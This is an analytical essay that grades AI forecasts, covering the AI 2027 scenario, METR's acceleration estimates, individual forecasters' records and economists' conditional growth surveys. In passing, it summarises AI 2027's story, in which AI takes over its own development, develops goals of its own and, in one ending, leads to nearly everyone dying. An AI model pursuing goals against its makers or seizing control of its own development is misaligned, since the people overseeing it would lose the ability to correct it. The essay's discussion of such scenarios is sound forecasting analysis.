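A few weeks earlier, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment in the organisation. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute to them.

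Both accounts could be right. The companies use AI in different ways and measure progress with different indexes, and METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. A forecast of the best available model depends on the fastest company, so a steady trend at Google wouldn't cancel out an acceleration elsewhere.

At the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. This may not contradict the October report, because AI could be contributing a great deal without changing the trend. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and AI may be supplying the extra effort the company needs to keep the same pace. A company's models therefore aren't necessarily improving faster just because AI writes most of its code.

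### Knowledge against incentive

AI companies may well exaggerate their models' capabilities to investors or customers, but in safety documents they are tempted to understate them, because a company that admits to a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or pay for stricter safeguards. The survey of 16 employees leaned towards finding Claude less capable. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated how fast progress was accelerating.

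The estimates for autumn 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up in capabilities at 1.5 times or more, and its card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. Polls of staff about their own productivity gave a figure of 12 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 times was far closer to the system cards, and METR attributes its difference from the Haiku figure to newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. A reader without inside information would have done well to start from the cautious official figure, treat it as slightly out of date, and ignore the polls.

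Insiders' knowledge of the next model has helped them most in forecasting how well AI will do difficult technical work. Altman and the head of Google DeepMind expected the advances in mathematics when most published researchers did not. This knowledge helps less in forecasting how many people will use AI or how much time it will save them, because those depend on customers the staff may know little about. In Anthropic's survey, the answers about 2030 mostly reflect beliefs about how long fast progress will last, because the models of 2029 don't exist yet.

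Anthropic could easily make its staff's knowledge far more useful. It already forecasts the scores of future models and has shown those forecasts to METR. If it gave METR a median and an 80% range for each new model's scores before training finished, METR could keep them private and publish them with the actual scores on the day of release. Rivals would learn nothing before then, and at the current rate of releases the public would have a scored record of insider forecasts within a year or two.

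## Dated scenarios and individual forecasts, graded afterwards

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop over the next few years. Its main authors were former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who work together as the AI Futures Project. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. By early 2027 the agents can do nearly all of the company's programming, and about a year later AI is far better than the best humans at every mental task. The story has two endings, one in which nearly everyone dies and one in which a short slowdown narrowly prevents this.

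The writer of a scenario has to make predictions fit together, whereas a survey collects them separately. Published researchers could put HLMI twelve years before AI's first solution to a famous mathematical problem because nobody asked them for a single story containing both. Writing the story can also expose gaps in the writer's thinking. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said the authors tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable.

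But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario contains ten independent developments that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 11%. Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story.

Choosing the most likely outcome at every step can also leave a scenario with too few surprises. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that it doesn't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has this problem.

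According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the story, and others on the team had later dates. The team kept 2027 in the title because he still thought it the most likely single year, and partly because changing it would have been annoying. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean the team expected reality to be slower.

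### Turning a story into a pace ratio

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. A ratio of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its value rose at about a third of the predicted pace (2/6 = 0.33). If "June" means the end of the month, the ratio is closer to 0.5, and the project's own figure was 0.44. Over such a short period, a few weeks can change the ratio a great deal.

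| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Rising from an assumed level in April 2025 | Only around that starting level by the end of 2025 |

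The project estimated that overall progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged the predictions within categories such as revenue and computing power, then averaged across the categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Without that grouping, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors sensibly preferred the lower figure, although it made their forecast look worse, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative about the pace of progress.

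The ratio for METR's 80% time horizon depended on which version of their prediction the authors used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model in which full automation of programming arrived on the story's schedule. It was only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had shown the public, which contained an error.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use the overall ratio to adjust their dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all programming to far surpassing humans during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which would move the change to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation is valid only if a ratio measured during fairly ordinary progress still holds when AI does most of the research,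 which nobody has been able to check.

### The 2026 regrade

In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may come from the authors' decision to stop grading predictions whose dates had long passed. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified had been one of their clearest misses. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but the February and August figures aren't directly comparable as a result.

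The authors called their forecast of rising public concern about AI their biggest error, because the poll they had chosen showed no increase. They also expected China to merge its AI projects under state control by mid-2026, but found no sign of this. OpenAI and Anthropic also hadn't reached the level of security that the story gives OpenBrain.

The scenario's largest underestimate was revenue. It has the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion. A company can evidently earn far more than expected even when its models do much less on their own than expected. Naam calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100, though he credits its authors with warning that benchmark times and real working times could differ widely.

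### The authors' own dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their median forecasts for years, so readers can see how each changed his mind. The table gives their forecasts for when AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Entries up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
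|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025. Lifland did so partly because the team had corrected mistakes in its model and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. A new version of the model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one, in large part because the team expected AI to speed up research less before then.

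The dates moved earlier again in April 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both men shortened their estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from five and a half months to between four and four and a half, based on newer data from METR. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to automate all programming from three years to one, citing his subjective judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive.

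The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

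### Sound updating or instability

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives, so a revision is not a fault in itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland also publish their reasons, so readers can disagree with a particular step, which they can't do with a survey median that has moved by thirteen years.

However, a good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict from the last one. From early 2025 to November 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date later four times in a row and then earlier three times in a row. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, seven revisions would change direction at most once only 11% of the time. This is weak evidence, since some of the moves were tiny, but it suggests that he adjusted too slowly both times. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, similarly argued that everyone who changed their dates in November should have made many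 of these updates months before. He still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

The model's performance is more worrying. In August the project had three ways of estimating when AI would automate all programming, and all three gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Less than three months later, METR's report implied that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

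The failure concerned the same quantity that the authors had graded as behind schedule nine months earlier. In February they judged that AI's help with software research at the end of 2025 had only reached about the level they originally assumed for April, roughly eight months behind the story. In November they judged AI's contribution to be five months ahead of it. The two measures aren't identical, and the second covers only Anthropic, but a swing of about a year in nine months shows that nobody can measure this quantity well.

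Lifland and colleagues got new dates by keeping the existing model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. They are a small, extreme group from a model whose predictions had just been far off, so the exact month means little. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

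Moving the dates earlier was right if METR's estimate is even roughly correct. The size of the move is harder to defend because much of it depends on one report about one company, with some key findings removed. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. An institution with a two-year plan shouldn't rewrite it each time these medians move, but throughout the plan it could reasonably treat full automation of AI research before the end of 2028 as a serious possibility.

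### Two forecasters who marked themselves

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, entered AI Digest's survey on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she reports overestimating progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. People are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical value.

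Cotra's best guess is that the survey gave her too low a baseline for 2024. She had multiplied that baseline by about 3.8. A friend of hers found a figure of $6.4 billion instead, and the same multiple of that gives $24 billion. If her friend's figure is right, the low baseline explains about half of the miss.

Because Cotra published all the numbers behind an older forecast, readers can trace its error to one of them. In 2020 she used the computing power that transformative AI might need to estimate when it would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes training 3.7 times as efficient and the second 243 times.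 Cotra had written at the time that she had done very little research on this input.

Her forecasts for the end of 2026 are also specific enough to grade, though one may be impossible to settle: her median for the longest 50% time horizon is 24 hours, and METR can reliably measure only up to 16. Her revenue median of $110 billion looks low again, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by July. She also put about 80% on AI still being unable to write a publishable paper from scratch for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but this year's mathematical results have probably proved that wrong.

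Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, underestimated progress on benchmarks. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI passed that a year early, reaching about 40%. He predicted 23% for the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems, but the best score was 53% by the end of 2025. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. His forecast of six hours for METR's 80% time horizon looks accurate, but his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high.

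Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sound way to handle uncertainty, but the forecast will miss if either trend continues. Cotra's benchmark forecasts were too high for 2025 and Todd's were too low only months later, so one year's results are weak evidence of whether a forecaster generally leans high or low.

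In his October 2026 review, Todd ranks groups of forecasters as well as himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. He found that developments the leaders expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. By the ratio used for *AI 2027*, that is between a third and all of the predicted pace.

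That correction is useful but rough, because the longest delay is three times the shortest. It also depends on how one interprets the predictions. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was about a month late if it referred to Anthropic, but still hasn't come true if it referred to programmers everywhere.

### Forecasters who expected less

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, predicted from the start that superhuman AI programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected.

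*My AI Predictions for 2027*, by a programmer who thought the scenario far too fast, includes forecasts that by the end of 2027 there will be few job losses outside some specific fields, software projects will not have sped up substantially, and AI will still be unable to outperform most programmers or AI researchers. In the discussion under the post, a member of the AI Futures team replied that everyone on the team also expected the main milestones after 2027. At that point the two sides differed more in confidence than in their central forecasts. The November revision has since widened the gap, and the programmer's forecasts run for another year.

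So far, the forecasters who expected slower change have been the most accurate about jobs and output. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks where the job losses and economic growth are. Todd expects far more from AI, but he had also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and he agrees that large effects on employment and GDP haven't appeared. Their absence doesn't refute *AI 2027*, in which the boom in robots and factories comes in 2028.

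Sceptics have done much worse on technical progress. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's advances in mathematics when he made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus had a stronger case in May 2026, when he objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to reading too much into METR's graph. The graph covers only software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable enough for most work. OpenAI and Google later reported short task lengths for their internal work, which supports his point about reliability.

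Better benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle this argument. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about HLMI, because one thinks benchmarks reveal less about it. A planner concerned with jobs needs to know how each forecaster infers effects on work from benchmark scores, since forecasters who expect faster progress have been least accurate at that step.

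### Who publishes, and which forecasts get graded

Few people write detailed scenarios, and those who do tend to think that something dramatic will happen soon. Lifland knew about this bias, and in 2021 he deliberately gave less weight to the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those with short timelines. Three years later he moved his own median from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending so much time with such people. They may well have had better arguments, but their later agreement with him is weaker evidence than it seems.

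Readers also hear most about forecasts that succeeded. If 50 people publish scenarios and each has a 5% chance of looking accurate by luck, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. *AI 2027* is less open to this objection than a forecast that somebody rediscovers after it comes true, because it was widely read from the beginning. Todd's and Cotra's reviews have a different limitation, because both were willing to publish their mistakes and forecasters with worse records may be less willing.

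Authors who grade their own predictions can choose which ones count and how strictly to read them. The AI Futures Project now campaigns for a pause in AI development, so it has an interest in showing that its warning is on schedule. In its favour, it chose the lower average in February and admitted that one passage it had marked as accurate was already true when the story came out.

Outside graders face the same choices. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent check after six months, found that a model had beaten the computer-use score the story gave for August, but only in October. The forecast succeeds if graded on the level, but might not if graded on the date. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a 2024 essay of the same name, gives an "on track" verdict to the claim that AI would outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. That verdict rests mainly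 on benchmark scores, and a grader who used data on real work might well have reached a different one. The scorecard's only "Wrong" verdict depends partly, its author says, on reading ambiguous claims as a careful reader would have in 2024.

Some of the most important predictions have not been graded. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model shares its makers' goals the way they can grade a test score. The part that made *AI 2027* famous, in which AI takes over its own development, doesn't begin until January 2027. Every grade so far therefore covers the part in which AI mostly gets better at programming, which many forecasters who rejected the rest of the scenario also expected.

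## Economists' forecasts that depend on how far AI advances

Someone who knows that AI will be able to do a bookkeeper's work by 2028 still doesn't know how many bookkeepers will have jobs that year. Survey organisers can link AI capability to economic outcomes by asking for conditional forecasts. They describe a level of capability, ask how likely it is, and then ask what growth or employment would be if AI reached it.

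Karger and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A thinks rapid AI progress is 40% likely and expects the economy to grow by 8% a year with it and 2% without it, so her overall forecast is 4.4%. Forecaster B thinks it is 10% likely and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without it, so his overall forecast is 2.8%. The overall forecasts alone don't show that the two disagree mainly about how likely rapid AI progress is. If B adopted A's 40%, his forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing about two-thirds of the gap.

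Separate answers also help organisers catch mistakes, because a forecaster's overall figure should equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each scenario is. But only one scenario will come true, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others. A world with rapid AI progress would also probably differ from today's in ways besides its AI, so the gap between two scenarios isn't purely AI's effect.

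### Three versions of 2030

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on it, compared with about 15 minutes for the ESPAI, and experts earned $100 an hour.

Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists the team had hoped to include. The team gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents to correct for these imbalances.

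The survey used the same three scenarios for the end of 2030 as LEAP. Besides the software jobs and novels described earlier, they cover most kinds of work:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as an able PhD student's, but few new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion parts | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
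| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints | A company could replace nearly all its staff | No human does it better |
| Management | AI handles clear errands of up to an hour | AI runs projects lasting several days | AI runs a company as well as a very good chief executive |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Driverless taxis go wherever a person could drive | They also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

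A capability counts only if AI can do the work about as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's salary. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many people use it, and respondents were told that regulation or slow integration might delay its use.

Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel in 2030. This question avoids the main fault in LEAP's original one. The table shows each group's average probabilities.

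| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI specialists | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Forecasts vary much more within each group than between the groups. Among AI specialists, a quarter gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

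These probabilities already look dated. When LEAP put the same question to its panel in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, twice the median in Karger's sample. In the slow scenario, AI still rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems at the end of 2030, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The panel could still choose "slow" because of robots and cars, but 39% now seems too high for that scenario.

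### Growth close to trend

The next table gives each group's median forecasts. Total factor productivity is the amount of output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| Measure | Group | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
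| | AI specialists | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| | Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| | Public | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in total factor productivity, 2025–2029 | Economists | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| | AI specialists | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| | Superforecasters | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| | Public | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Participation rate, start of 2030 | Economists | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
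| | AI specialists | 61.3% | 62.0% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| | Superforecasters | 62.0% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| | Public | 62.0% | 62.0% | 61.7% | 60.2% |

Overall, economists expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, almost the same as the 2.4% of the previous five years, although they thought moderate or rapid AI progress was more likely than not. Their forecast was still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts the team compared it with.

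In written explanations of their forecasts, economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration to offset some of AI's benefit. Shortages of power, chips and data centres, they expected, would limit how fast firms could use AI.

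The dates in the questions may make the rapid forecast look more cautious than it is, but they can't be the main reason it is so low. The growth question covers the years up to the start of 2030, while the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030. If growth stayed at 2.4% for four years, it would have to reach about 7% in the fifth for the average to be 3.3%. But even for the late 2040s, long after such AI would have arrived, the median economist expected only 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario, while AI specialists expected 5.3%.

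The economists expect labor force participation in 2030 to be 2.2 percentage points lower if AI advances rapidly than if it advances slowly, a difference of about six million Americans at the current population. They expect unemployment to be only one point higher, at 6% instead of 5%, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the rate to fall to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute about ten million lost jobs to AI. That job-loss estimate is sensitive to how the answers are weighted. The unweighted median was 58%, and each percentage point represents about 2.7 million people.

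The economists were also less sure about growth in the rapid scenario. Their typical 80% range up to 2030 ran from 1.2% to 5.5%, compared with 1.0% to 4.0% overall. Some pointed out that very capable AI could shrink the economy through war, unrest or people leaving work in large numbers.

Respondents also forecast the effects of six policies. Economists thought that paying to retrain workers who lose jobs to automation would raise labor force participation by half a percentage point by 2030, or by one point in the rapid scenario, and about 72% of them supported doing so. They expected a government job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy on the list, but only 14% of them supported it, compared with 57% of the public.

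### Is the disagreement about AI or the economy?

Karger and colleagues divided the spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts. (The spread here is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.)

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
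| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. About 98% of the disagreement concerns what AI would do to the economy, and 2% concerns how far AI will advance. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025 after comparing published forecasts, finding that people mostly accepted the same economics and disagreed about future AI.

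The survey's overall growth forecast depends partly on how little the economists expect growth to differ between scenarios. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of about 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Because they expect that scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth, this difference in probability changes the overall forecast by about a tenth of a point. If they expected 20% growth in the rapid scenario, it would change the forecast by more than two points. The team also capped growth at 10% a year to stop a few extreme answers from dominating, which reduced the influence of people who expect AI to transform the economy.

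Karger and Cunningham could therefore both be right, because Cunningham was describing a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, few of whom took part in the survey. Some respondents may also have taken the same label to mean different kinds of AI. Those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed that thinking would advance faster and robots more slowly, but the team believes this had little effect on the result.

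The LEAP panel's economists gave rapid progress twice the probability and still forecast 2.5% growth, because shifting the probabilities changes the overall forecast only slightly. If economists now put 10% on slow progress, 60% on moderate and 30% on rapid, their overall growth forecast would rise from about 2.5% to about 2.8%, based on the forecasts in the table. Better forecasts of AI would barely help these economists predict growth by 2030, because most of their uncertainty is about things other than how far AI advances.

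Forecasts differ more by profession when people are asked to suppose that AI has advanced rapidly. On the LEAP panel, the median forecast for growth up to 2030 in that scenario was 3% among economists and 5% among computer scientists. Karger's own sample did not include computer scientists. Neither group has a record on such questions yet. The survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to it. Caution about economic effects can also be a mistake, as it was when well-informed forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue.

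### What a test result would change

Conditional questions can also link a test result to the pace of AI progress. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported on a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute involving eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an older one, and its methods need half as much power to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

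The specialists' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The organisers then asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the specialists', which barely changed at 20.5%.

By contrast, a score well above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have changed few participants' minds, because many already expected models to saturate it by 2027. People learn little from a result they expect. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will pass a test, and gives faster progress a 20% chance, can raise that chance to at most about 22% when AI passes. A company or government that wants early warning should therefore choose tests whose results are still uncertain.

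The groups continued to disagree about the consequences for society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid. The specialists' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose that progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained.

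The specialists generally took a threefold speed-up to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expected to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters disagreed about whether the speed-up implied AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme changes. The groups had only eight and ten participants, so one or two people could have moved a median a long way. But the pattern resembles the one in Karger's survey, where people who agreed on what AI can do still disagreed widely about its effects.

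### From 0.1% to 30% a year

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to yearly growth over the next decade. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about how much work AI can do, how quickly the economy can use it, and whether AI can make discoveries by itself.

The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. He calculated that AI would raise American productivity by a total of about 0.7% over ten years. His estimates for GDP are slightly higher because they include extra investment, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts them to 0.12% a year.

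Acemoglu estimates the total gain from AI by multiplying the share of the economy it affects by the average cost saving in that share. He argues that AI can learn "easy" tasks, such as transcribing a recording, where success is simple to define and check, but does much worse at "hard" ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, where success depends on context and may not show for years. He therefore assumes that AI affects only about 5% of output. A total gain of 0.7% then implies that AI saves about 14% of the cost of the work it affects.

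*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies a similar formula to experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, and estimates a productivity gain of 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. It multiplies the share of tasks AI can do (19.9%) by the expected productivity gain on those tasks as models improve (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%). Its estimate is higher than Acemoglu's entirely because its share of tasks is four times as large and its expected gain on those tasks is seven times as large.

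The 20% is too high because the formula requires the cost saving, not the productivity gain. A worker who is 175% more productive finishes a job in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labour cost. Using 64% reduces the total gain to about 7%, or 0.7% a year. The total is still ten times Acemoglu's productivity estimate, and the difference comes entirely from assumptions about which tasks AI can do and how well.

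The estimates in the middle of the range differ more in their assumptions about how quickly firms can put AI to use. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, reasoning that profitable technology attracts investment. An estimate from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, was about 0.5 points. Its economists gave more weight to regulation, licensing and liability. They also allowed for an effect named after the economist William Baumol, in which products get cheaper in industries that become more productive, and people spend a growing share of their money on services that have not improved. If AI transforms software but hardly changes nursing, nursing becomes a larger part of the economy and holds back average growth.

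Growth estimates above a few percent a year depend on AI also making discoveries. In standard growth theory, living standards rise in the long run because researchers find new ideas, which everyone can use at the same time. The supply of human researchers grows slowly, but if AI can do the research, the supply grows with computing power, and the new ideas help build more and better AI. In AI Frontiers' example, growth might then rise from 2% in the first year to 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth. Growth speeds up like this only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than good ideas become harder to find.

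In one scenario by the economist Anton Korinek, growth reaches 18% a year. AI Frontiers puts this at 25 times Acemoglu's estimate, but that compares Korinek's yearly rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total. The yearly rates differ by a factor of about 250.

The two economists are forecasting different things. Acemoglu estimates the effect of AI that does a small share of today's tasks, while Korinek asks what would follow if AI could do almost everything people do. In a review of the arguments that Karger and colleagues cite, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who are sympathetic to the idea of explosive growth, gave it only about even odds by 2100, even if AI can broadly replace human labour. For a plan that runs to 2028, the assumptions about tasks and adoption matter far more than the theory of explosive growth.

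### Capability or adoption

People who expect AI's economic effects to depend mainly on its capabilities argue that the difference between easy and hard tasks, such as checking a sum and checking a diagnosis, is one of degree, and that AI has been moving on to harder ones. They also argue that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can help with its own adoption, for instance by handling the paperwork that regulators require. The time a technology takes to spread through the economy also varies, from about 40 years for electricity to about 20 for computers. A firm that can use an AI worker for less than it costs to employ a human one has a strong reason to reorganise, and its competitors then have to follow.

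Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue the opposite in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities, though they agree that AI is transformative and expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work, which makes test scores a poor guide to how it performs in much of the economy.

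Slow diffusion of AI through the economy is compatible with very short timelines for AI itself, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out. The delay can come from factories and robots that take years to build, from voters and unions who object, or from the "productivity J-curve", in which firms at first become less productive because they are spending time and money on reorganising. In medicine, for example, AI reads many medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it has to deal with device regulators, insurers' payment rules and the question of who is liable if the software misses a tumour.

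The evidence from early 2026 mostly favoured the view that adoption determines how fast AI affects the economy. In May, AI Frontiers reported US Census data showing that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had adopted AI. Wage gaps between occupations should narrow if AI is taking over hard tasks as well as easy ones, but they hadn't, and researchers weren't producing more patents per person.

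The evidence on jobs is mixed. In one study that Karger and colleagues review, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar fall among young workers, but the fall was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. In February 2026 an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in the most exposed industries had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages in those industries hadn't fallen. If employers simply needed fewer workers, wages should have weakened too.

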